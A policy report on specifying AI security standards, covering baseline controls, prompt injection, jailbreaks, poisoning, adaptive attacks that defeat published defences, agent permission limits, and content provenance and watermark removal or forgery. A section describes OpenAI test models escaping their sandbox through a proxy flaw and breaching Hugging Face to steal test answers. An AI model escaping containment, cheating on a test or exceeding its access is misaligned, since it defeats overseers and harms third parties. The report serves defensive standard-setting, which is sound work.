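The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page reports 92% fewer insurance claims by organisations with the controls in place. An earlier official figure was 80%, according to CyberSmart (2024). Under the newer figure, these organisations' claims rate is about a twelfth of everyone else's, rather than a fifth. A minister said in 2024 that the newer figure meant the UK government could "now prove" that the scheme drives better security.

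Comparing insurance claims between certified and uncertified firms can overstate the certificate's effect, because careful firms are more likely to seek one. Suppose the certificate does nothing, and each year 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms make a claim. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of the rest are, 1.4% of certified firms and 4.6% of uncertified firms will make a claim. The certificate would then appear to prevent about 70% of claims.

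Selection of this kind would have to be extreme to produce a 92% lower claims rate by itself. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, careful firms would need to make claims at about a twelfth of the rate of careless ones. Much of what makes a firm careful is that it already installs updates and limits access, so the insurance figures are better evidence that these controls reduce claims than that certification does.

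Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) provides similar evidence. It surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Holders thought it highly likely that they would have used the controls anyway, though people tend to overstate their own good practice when asked such questions. Holders also rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the other organisations. The scheme may have increased their worry, or firms that were already worried may have been more likely to join.

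The evaluation also cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities reachable from the internet, and none were mitigated without them. That result doesn't depend on which firms sign up. But the study measured vulnerabilities mitigated rather than break-ins prevented, and the scheme is aimed at common attacks that use readily available tools.

The government could easily arrange a better study by raffling free certification among firms that apply for it and comparing the winners' later claims with the losers'. Most eligible organisations remained uncertified in early 2024. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts the number of certificates then at just over 31,000, among more than five million eligible organisations.

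In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan also looked at single controls, comparing clients' security questionnaires with their claims. Firms that automatically applied secure settings to their machines were about six times less likely to have an incident, while firms that required a second proof of identity at every important login were only 1.4 times less likely. A Microsoft study from the same year found that this second proof cut the risk of a compromised account by about 99%. These findings can both be true, because an attacker who can't get into an account may still get in through an unpatched server. The questionnaires have the same selection problem as Cyber Essentials, and firms may overstate their controls because they fill them in to get insurance.

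None of this evidence comes from companies protecting the weights of a leading model. It supports baseline controls against ordinary criminals, roughly RAND's first two levels, but is much less informative about the higher levels.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Ordinary controls had their best recent test by accident, when an autonomous AI system broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it during an internal test of hacking ability. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, both with weakened refusals. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and they cheated by taking them from its production database.

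The test environment had no direct internet access. It could only fetch software packages through an internal proxy, and the models found a previously unknown flaw in that proxy. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the target's side. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses to run code on a processing machine. From there, the models gained control of the underlying server, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

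| Step | Relevant ordinary control | Would it have mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| Escape through OpenAI's package proxy | Patching; restricted network access | Patching no, as there was no patch. The restriction existed and failed |
| Dataset runs code at Hugging Face | Refusing code that arrives with data, or isolating it | Very probably |
| Theft of credentials | Least privilege; keys that expire quickly | Probably, by leaving less to steal |
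| Spread between clusters | Internal network barriers; alarms that someone answers at weekends | Probably, by limiting the damage |

The fixes support this reading. Hugging Face closed the route through datasets, replaced credentials, tightened the rules on what its clusters would run, and arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. Tailscale, whose networking product the agent abused with a stolen key, said that short-lived machine identities, network logs and safer defaults could have reduced the risk. These measures are conventional, although Tailscale has a commercial interest in recommending them.

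The failure at OpenAI is more worrying for standards writers. The company already had an isolated environment with one narrow way out, and an auditor might well have approved it in June. The October guidance recommends much the same arrangement, with a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored gateway. More importantly, it adds that organisations should expect agents to find and exploit flaws frequently. An assessor should therefore ask what happens if the gateway fails, then have testers start from a compromised gateway and see whether another barrier or an alarm stops them.

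We cannot say that any one control would have prevented the breach. An agent blocked at the dataset loader would have tried other routes, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes that the best models without guardrails will find an exploit if there is one.

### Can controls written for human attackers keep up?

An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that defenders who wait for human approval lose time that an AI attacker doesn't. Hugging Face, for example, detected an intrusion only after the attacker had stolen keys and reached private data. A break-in investigated by Unit 42, a security company's research arm, also supports the argument. A human left the tactical work to AI agents, which finished by writing an 80-page report on the victim's weaknesses. SC Media reports that the break-in took under ten hours.

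Being able to make many attempts improves an attacker's odds more than making clever ones. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* suggests that an agent can try 500 routes where a human might try five. If each route independently has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 2.5% with five attempts and 92% with 500. To bring that back to 2.5%, the defender would have to make each route a hundred times less likely to work.

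RAND's security levels look dated because they grade attackers partly by budget. In the UK AI Security Institute's December test, a model took over a hardened but undefended network for a median of $168, well below the $1,000 budget RAND gives an amateur attacker.

But the objection applies to some controls much more than others. Controls lose most of their value if they work by tiring the attacker out or depend on a person who may not read an alert for days. Removing an attack route works however fast the attacker is. If a data loader can't run code, every attempt to make it do so will fail. Unit 42's attackers needed no new kind of flaw, and Kaspersky found nothing novel in the techniques used on Hugging Face. According to an article in SC Media, the bugs that mattered there were in ordinary isolation and data-processing code. These cases support applying the old controls more completely.

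The time limits in ordinary security controls need rewriting for AI systems. Cyber Essentials allows 14 days to install important security updates, which is long compared with a ten-hour break-in. SP 800-53 leaves many time limits blank, so an overlay could set them for AI systems without changing the catalogue. The right values are uncertain, and a rushed update can take a service down, so a committee should set the limits provisionally and review them every year.

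Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it had to switch to an open model on its own machines. A standard could require organisations to choose and test a model for this work before an emergency. This would only be an activity requirement, but it would be inexpensive to meet and an outsider could check it.

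For baseline controls the evidence supports more. A standard can set method requirements for login, updates, logging and network barriers, and for weights it can state a result (again, the wording is invented):

> No account outside the approved list shall be able to read any copy of the weights. The assessor shall test this from at least one unlisted account on every system that holds a copy.

It takes no trial to show that an account that can't read a file can't copy it. But the requirement doesn't address a corrupt employee on the access list or a flaw in the software that enforces it, so a developer that expects state attackers also needs RAND's further measures. For those measures, a standard can require a dated plan and evidence of progress without requiring the developer to claim success.

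## Can defences against manipulating a model be specified?

Even if an access rule stops a stranger from opening a file, an agent with permission to open it may follow instructions in an email and send the stranger the contents. Language models have three weaknesses of this kind that ordinary software lacks.

- Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon. A "jailbreak" is a request worded so that the model answers anyway. The attacker is the user.
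- In prompt injection, the attacker is usually somebody else, who plants instructions where an innocent user's agent will read them.
- In data poisoning, the attacker gets examples into the material on which a model trains. The finished model then misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears.

### Why these weaknesses are hard to close

Databases once had a similar problem. A website that pasted a visitor's name into a database command could run whatever the visitor typed. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no such separation, because the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach it as one sequence of word fragments. Developers can mark where the web page begins and train the model to ignore instructions after the mark, but the model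 only learns a tendency to ignore them, which the software does not enforce.

Complete separation would also make agents much less useful. If a user writes "book the hotel that Anna recommends in her email", the agent has to act on something in the email. *PIArena* (2026), which presents a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, describes attacks that a detector looking for instructions would miss, because the planted text contains only false information relevant to the user's question.

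Refusal is also a learned tendency, and it may not extend to requests worded unlike anything in the training data. Poisoning works because a model learns its behaviour from data, so a planted document can act much like a planted line of code. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the poisoning. If the phrase that triggers the planted behaviour appears in one of every ten million normal requests, a test of 100,000 such requests has about a 1% chance of including it.

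### A shared vocabulary

NIST's draft SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), came out on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The table applies some of these categories to the three weaknesses, using simplified illustrations rather than NIST's wording.

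| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Use | Use | Training |
| What the attacker controls | Their own requests | Something the model will read | Some of the training material |
| Typical goal | Forbidden help | Stolen data or an unwanted action | A hidden fault to exploit later |
| Useful knowledge | Which wordings the model refuses | Which tools the agent has | Where the developer gets its data |

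The draft continues a series. The previous edition, also by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), introduced an index so that people could cite a single attack or mitigation. In slides on that edition, Vassilev listed compliance-checking products and university courses among the things it would make easier. According to NIST (2026), the new draft concentrates on agents and has a second index for attacks on them. NIST wants other standards to use the draft's terms.

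Shared terms for attacks are needed because current definitions differ. OWASP defines prompt injection as any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This includes jailbreaks, which researchers usually count separately. A company could therefore report a dozen prompt injections under OWASP's definition and none under a researcher's. A buyer and a supplier who cite the same index entry at least mean the same attack, and a tester can list the entries that a test left out.

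None of this makes an attack harder to carry out. When NIST announced an earlier edition, it warned that developers had "no foolproof defense". NIST says the 2025 edition covers mitigations and the limitations of some of them.

### The OWASP list and ISO/IEC 27090

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications is less formal and probably much more widely read. Its third version appeared on 4 August. According to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (2026)是什麼？* (chichi0513, 2026), the top five risks are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, the supply chain, and poisoning of data and models. The other five are unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the numerical indexes that models use to look up documents, and careless handling of outputs.

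Prompt injection has now ranked first in three consecutive editions of OWASP's top ten list of LLM risks, but the ranking reflects what practitioners worry about. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims didn't notice the attacks, or if criminals still found stolen passwords easier to use. The list doesn't contain enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

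The more useful change is that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. An agent has excessive agency when it has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires. OWASP recommends reducing all three, and advises designers to assume that an attacker using prompt injection will eventually get past the model's instructions. In September, OWASP (2026) released an "Agent Control Standard", which is not a formal standard.

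ISO/IEC 27090 is the formal international standard on security threats to AI systems. A catalogue record for ISO/IEC (2026) lists it as published by mid-October. According to ISO's abstract, quoted in *ISO/IEC 27090*, it gives guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating threats such as data poisoning and model theft, and treats established cybersecurity practice as still essential. It therefore offers advice rather than criteria that a system can pass or fail. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide, shaped the standard, according to its home page, so agreement between the two is not independent support for either.

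The commentary *AI security standard 27090* notes that work on ISO/IEC 27090 started in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Four years of development is not unusual for an international standard, but a defence against prompt injection rarely stays effective that long.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails will try something else, and may have read the paper describing the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much this matters. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each of 12 published defences with methods that adapted after failed attempts. In most of the automated attacks, a program proposed an input, scored how close it came to working, and used the score to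 improve the next one. More than 500 people also competed online to break some of the defences.

Most of the 12 had originally reported success rates for attackers close to zero. Most of the new rates were above 90%.

| Type of defence | Examples | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording around the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
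| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker shouldn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the first row, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A buyer comparing those published figures would therefore have learned almost nothing about which product to trust. On a subset of cases that both people and programs attempted, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A laboratory that uses only automated attacks may therefore report a defence as safer than it is.

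These rates do not predict how often ordinary criminals will succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. Against the filters, the attacking program also saw the filter's confidence score, which an outside attacker might not. The tests differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is the best filter. Even so, the fall from near-perfect protection to almost none is far too large for the set-up to explain.

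### Have newer defences done better?

Results from 2026 mostly show the same pattern, though some of the figures are lower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of seven defences. With a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. With a second model, the gap was 11.5 points.

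All seven defences were among the 12 that Nasr and colleagues had already broken, mostly with success rates above 90%. The defences had not improved between the two studies. The two teams used different models, different attacks and different amounts of effort, and a small model may also be too weak to carry out some of the attacker's instructions. An adaptive success rate therefore depends partly on the attacker.

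*PIArena* found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks got past each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. It suggests combining detectors that rely on unrelated signals, since an attacker would have to fool all of them at once. This is reasonable, but Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters, so anyone selling such a combination should have to show how the whole set performs against adaptive attacks.

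*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, a defence that allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This was a check in the application's ordinary code that examined each response before the user saw it. It was the only defence that held when the study tested nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks, using an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to try to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, each leaked all the secrets.

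The task suited that defence because the testers knew exactly which secrets must not leak. Ordinary code can't check as reliably for "anything that would help a poisoner" or "a payment the customer didn't want". But the result suggests looking outside the model for defences that a standard could rely on.

### What filters and training cost

A filter that catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones can still produce mostly false alarms if malicious requests are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are malicious, the filter catches 95 of them but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

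An employee who spends two minutes on each alarm would need about 336 hours to review them all. If the filter blocks requests automatically, it refuses 9,999 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,000.

The 95% figure was also probably measured on a fixed set of attacks. If attackers adapt and 90% of their requests get through, the same filter catches ten malicious requests and still raises 9,999 false alarms. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless requests. Nasr and colleagues noticed this problem in their tests, where many successful injections looked so much like routine office messages that a filter could hardly block them without blocking real messages too.

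Running the filter only on relevant requests greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose all 100 malicious requests concern dangerous biology, and only 10,000 of the million requests touch on that subject. A filter that runs only on those 10,000 still catches 95 malicious requests but raises just 99 false alarms. In practice the error rate would probably be higher, since a student's question about a virus looks more like an attacker's than a request for a recipe does. Whether even the 9,999 mistaken refusals from filtering every request are too many depends on the harm. They would be too many for preventing rude poems, but may be acceptable for preventing a single serious attempt at a biological weapon.

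Training a model to resist attacks creates no queue of alarms, but it can similarly interfere with legitimate use. A model trained to disregard instructions in documents may also ignore Anna's hotel recommendation, and one trained to refuse dangerous requests more often may also refuse some harmless ones. A low attack success rate is therefore meaningless without a measure of how well the system still does its job, because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

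Filters and training are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful, though limited, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. If most attackers copy old tricks from a website, a filter that stops those tricks will prevent most of the harm they would have done, but it won't stop the few attackers who are willing to put in more effort.

### Limits on what an agent can do

The alternative is to accept that an attack will sometimes succeed and restrict what it can achieve. The designer decides what the agent may read, what it may change and where it may send things, then enforces those decisions in ordinary code, since a sentence in the prompt is not enough. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security-training company SANS and the cloud provider AWS call prompt instructions suggestions and say the real control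 is to deny anything not expressly allowed. AWS sells such controls and so benefits from this advice, but the test results above support it.

The table shows restrictions on a hypothetical agent that reads invoices from a company's inbox and pays them from an account holding $400,000. Each row adds a restriction to those above it.

| Restriction | The most a successful injection can do | Cost in usefulness |
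|---|---|---|
| None | Send $400,000 to the attacker | None |
| The agent can pay only approved suppliers | Overpay genuine suppliers, up to $400,000 | A new supplier waits for a person |
| It can pay no more than $5,000 a day | Overpay them by $5,000 a day | Large bills wait too |
| A person approves every payment | Nothing, unless the person approves it | Somebody checks every payment |

This table doesn't include the wording of the attack. A filter that stops 95% of malicious invoices lets through five in 100, and perhaps 90 in 100 once attackers adapt. Any one of them could empty the account. The daily limit holds however skilled the attacker is, provided that the code enforcing it has no flaw and the agent can't change it. It would also hold if poisoned training data or a model error caused the harmful payments.

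Limits are harder to enforce when they have to change as the work goes on. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test of Progent, an open-source tool that checks an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones. In their own tests, Progent's developers found that attacks succeeded only about 0.5–4.2% of the time and that the agent could still do its work. However, Progent uses a language model to widen the list in response to what the agent reads, and the outside test targets that model. An attacker who can get a new entry added to the list doesn't have to get past it. A fixed list would prevent this, but the agent would then stop whenever a job needed an action that nobody had foreseen.

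Human approval has a different weakness, which is that people who get too many requests will soon start clicking "yes" without reading. In October, the council that sets security rules for the payment-card industry called for people to approve agents' actions involving cardholder data (Pogorelec, 2026, *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*). If an agent asks for approval 400 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to check properly, the checking takes more than three hours. Approval works better for a few actions that are expensive or impossible to undo.

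Limits also don't prevent harm from the actions they permit. An agent allowed only to read documents and write summaries can still write a false summary. For most jailbreaks there is hardly anything to limit, because the harm is in the answer itself, and the chatbot needs no special permission to write it.

### What a standard could require

A standard shouldn't name a particular filter or training method as sufficient. MetaSecAlign's developers described it in July 2025, and Nasr and colleagues had broken it by October. A committee that chose it that summer and took four years to write the standard would publish in 2029. At most, the evidence supports an activity requirement that providers use some defence of this kind, record why they chose it, and replace it when it stops working.

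Permissions can support a result requirement, which might read like this (the wording is invented):

> The agent shall be unable to send data or money to any destination outside its approved list. The assessor shall test this by issuing forbidden commands directly to the agent's tools, without using the model.

Leaving the model out makes this an ordinary software test. Two laboratories should get the same result, and a new version of the model doesn't change it. The standard can't set the length of the list, since a travel agent's software needs to reach more places than a hospital's. But it can require the provider to write down the worst thing the agent could do within its permissions, which a buyer will find easier to judge than a success rate.

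For the defences that only lower a rate, standards bodies can set a method requirement for disclosure. Besides the number of attempts and the computing cost, which any red-teaming report should give, a provider should have to state

- the success rates of fixed and of adaptive attacks, separately;
- what the attackers knew about the defence and what feedback they got from it;
- whether people took part as well as programs;
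- the share of harmless requests that the defence blocked, and the share of ordinary tasks that the system still completed.

The second and third items matter as much as the first, because a weak test makes the defence look stronger than it is. Publishing failure rates probably helps attackers very little if the report leaves out the attacks themselves, and a determined attacker will assume the rate is above zero anyway. Some companies will still object that publication helps attackers.

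The tests need repeating whenever the model, its tools or the defence changes, and at fixed intervals, because attackers improve even when the product stays the same. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and supports securing AI through continuous monitoring and updating. A committee would still have to choose the interval. Three months would be a sensible starting point for agents that handle money or private data, given how quickly MetaSecAlign was broken.

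Standards have the fewest options for dealing with jailbreaks, because permissions rarely help and the other defences only reduce how often attacks succeed. If a provider can't reduce that rate enough for the most dangerous subjects, it can still limit the model's full abilities in those subjects to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. An assessor can test that restriction like any other account permission.

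## What can be specified for marking AI-generated content?

These defences do not affect a model's output once somebody has published it. A reader who sees a picture of a flooded street may still want to know whether it is a photograph or AI-generated. The two main ways providers mark their output are attaching a signed record of origin to the file and hiding a pattern, called a watermark, in the content itself.

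NIST surveyed both in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), which it finished in November 2024, when its consortium still had a working group on the subject. The survey describes techniques but sets no requirements. It also covers detectors that look for signs of AI in unmarked content, and ways to stop models from producing sexual images of children.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text so that machines can detect them. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a guide to the voluntary code that accompanies the law.

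### A signed record, from creation to checking

The usual format for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 of its specification in January. Suppose an image generator has just made the picture of the flooded street.

1. The software writes statements about the file. One of them is compulsory under C2PA's implementation guidance and gives whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. For a new picture, it also needs a code for the type of source, here a generative model.
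2. The software calculates a hash of the picture, a short string that changes completely if a single pixel changes, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key. A certificate links that key to the company.
4. It stores the record inside the image file.
5. A reader's software later recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer in a list of trusted ones.

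If someone crops the picture in software that supports the format, the software adds a second record that points to the first. Other software may drop the record, or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches the picture.

A valid record proves that the holder of the key made these statements and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true, as C2PA (2025) acknowledges. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user showed that its multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture that the camera hadn't taken.

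### Why a file format suits a standards body

A format succeeds if different companies' products can read one another's records, and anyone can test that. In a test with five image generators and five readers, for example, each generator writes 20 files and every reader opens all 100, for 500 readings. The testers then change one pixel in some files and sign others with an untrusted certificate, and the readers should report those faults. Each answer is right or wrong, so two laboratories have little reason to disagree, and a new model doesn't make the test out of date. C2PA also made its format easier to specify by reusing parts that already worked, such as the type of certificate that identifies websites.

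C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 member and affiliate organisations had live applications, but the share of online pictures that carry a record is probably still small.

The ISO version, ISO 22144, is taking longer. The German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Authenticity of information* (2025), dates the start of the project to October 2024 and still listed the text as a draft in July 2026. According to ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, the information-science association voted against a later draft. It thought the technical details were fine but wanted the drafters to double-check which versions of other standards the text cites. ISO has already published the first part of a related format, *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), in January 2025. Meanwhile, C2PA keeps revising its own specification, so ISO may publish an older edition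 than the one products use.

### Where the record gets lost

Copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can remove the record, according to the legal-news site Mondaq. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record, and plain text has no place to store one. Japanese broadcasters can't carry the records on their signals, according to *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026).

The biggest losses are probably on social media. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube indicated that the video was artificial, in a note inside the description. In a larger test that year, the publication Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on several platforms, which labelled about 30% of them. Neither test shows how often platforms deleted the records rather than keeping them but displaying nothing. Both tests came before the EU duty began, but the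 EU code may not change much here because it only "encourages" signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve the records.

C2PA's remedy is to combine the two techniques. If somebody strips the record from a picture, a watermark in the picture helps software find a copy of the record stored online, as slides from C2PA (2024) describe. This works only if the watermark survives and somebody keeps the copy.

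A viewer can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing record. 小寺 suggests that the format's role is reversing as generated video becomes indistinguishable from real footage. It may be more useful for helping a news organisation show that its own footage is real than for exposing fakes, which people hoped it would do.

### How a detector finds a text watermark

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, the software uses the preceding tokens and a secret key to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list". It then slightly raises the chance that the model picks a green token. The text reads as ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

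Let T be the number of tokens in the text, γ (gamma) the share of the vocabulary on each green list, and g the number of tokens that turn out to be green. A human writer who knows nothing of the key will still use about γT green tokens by luck, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test statistic, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that average:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1−γ))

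Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 tokens are green. Unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so z = 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Under a normal approximation, about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high. The detector declares a text watermarked if z passes a threshold, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes.

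The normal curve is only an approximation. Without a watermark, the count follows a binomial distribution, according to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). The exact chance in this example is closer to one in 75,000. Real writing also repeats phrases, so the tokens aren't fully independent. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test raised more false alarms in practice than the theory predicted. A standard should therefore require the false alarm rate to be tested on real human writing as well as calculated from a formula.

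Detection depends heavily on the length of the text. The table assumes that 65% of the tokens are green before editing, as in the example, and that editing then destroys the pattern in half of them.

| Tokens | z, unedited | z, after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 800 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Losing half the signal means the detector needs four times as much text for the same confidence. A stronger preference for green tokens would help, but it makes the writing worse.

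Anthropic's new models use a related method that avoids this trade-off. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), it is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The method does not change each word's probability, but uses the key to replace the random number that selects the word. The scoring formula is different, but the method still needs a long text and some freedom in choosing words. For example, only "Mathematica" is correct after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so that word cannot carry the watermark.

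A detector also can't distinguish text a model wrote from text it heavily edited. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will hand in a watermarked essay, because Claude chose every English word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that even proofreading may trigger detection, though Anthropic expects light corrections to leave too little of the watermark to detect. A school that treats a positive result as proof of cheating will sometimes punish students who wrote their own essays.

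### Editing, removal and forgery

Text watermarks can survive editing if the text is long enough. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) tested watermarked text that people had thoroughly paraphrased. Detection required 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. That is short enough for checking a long report, but most social-media posts have too few tokens for reliable detection after paraphrasing.

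Watermarks are much more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. At a 2024 contest held with NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the hidden watermarks from a set of images with little visible damage (Shamshad and colleagues, 2025). Attackers can also forge watermarks. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) describes an attack that queries models to learn how their text watermarks work. For under $50, it could forge or remove several such watermarks more than 80% of the time on average. A forger could make a defamatory text look like the output of a particular company's model. Newer methods may resist such attacks better, but a committee shouldn't assume that they do.

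Developers therefore guard their keys, and sometimes the detectors too, since an attacker with unlimited access could keep changing a text until the detector no longer flagged it. Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still couldn't test for Claude's watermark in late November. The secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the company's own figures. C2PA records don't have this problem, because checking a signature doesn't require the private key.

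Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can turn off the watermark, so marking will mostly identify content from people who weren't trying to hide its origin.

### Do labels change what people believe?

A mark that survives must still be shown to people, usually as a label. Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*). Labeling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling headlines "false".

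Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, which shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written the argument did not significantly change this effect, although nearly all of them believed the label. An argument can be good whoever wrote it, so this result is not very surprising.

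Both studies used text. A label may matter more on a realistic video of an event that never happened, since viewers believe such a video mainly because a camera seems to have recorded the event. Still, a standards committee cannot use these results to claim that labels protect people from persuasion. The better reason to require labels is that people may want to know whether content is AI-generated.

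### What the EU code fixes and what a standard could add

The code has 266 signatories, according to a list the European Commission (2026) updated in November. Of these, 103, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the part for providers. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have assessed the code as adequate, although under its own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

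The table sorts the main measures in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) by strength.

| Subject | What a provider has to do | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Files that can carry a record | Attach a signed one, following established standards | Method |
| Watermark | Add one of its own choice; for free-form text over 200 tokens, this is enough by itself | Activity |
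| Errors | Measure them and show that they are low, with no stated limit | Activity |
| Editing and attacks | Test against changes such as cropping, paraphrase and forgery | Activity |
| Combined detection | Adopt one of several ways to link detectors by 2 February 2027 | Activity |

The code doesn't name C2PA in its metadata measures, but IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the press, interprets those measures as referring to C2PA. Watermarks have no comparable interoperability standard. Providers test against internal benchmarks until recognised ones appear, so two companies can report "low" error rates that mean different things. Providers must offer detection for free, but they may limit text detectors to verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers.

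Linking the detectors raises the chance of a false alarm, a problem the code leaves open. If a service checks a human-written text against 20 companies' detectors, and each wrongly flags 1% of such texts independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If each detector's error rate is one in 10,000, the chance falls to 0.2%. Sharing one watermark between companies would also reduce false alarms. Google is working with OpenAI, NVIDIA and others on SynthID, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

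For signed records, the evidence already supports a result requirement (the wording is invented):

> A reader shall display the origin statement in every valid file in Annex A and shall report a fault in every altered one.

A similar rule could cover platforms, where it would do the most good. An assessor would upload 100 files, download them again and count how many still have valid records. Platforms usually compress pictures, which breaks the original hash, so they would have to add a new signed record, as editing software does. This would add some cost but require no new research.

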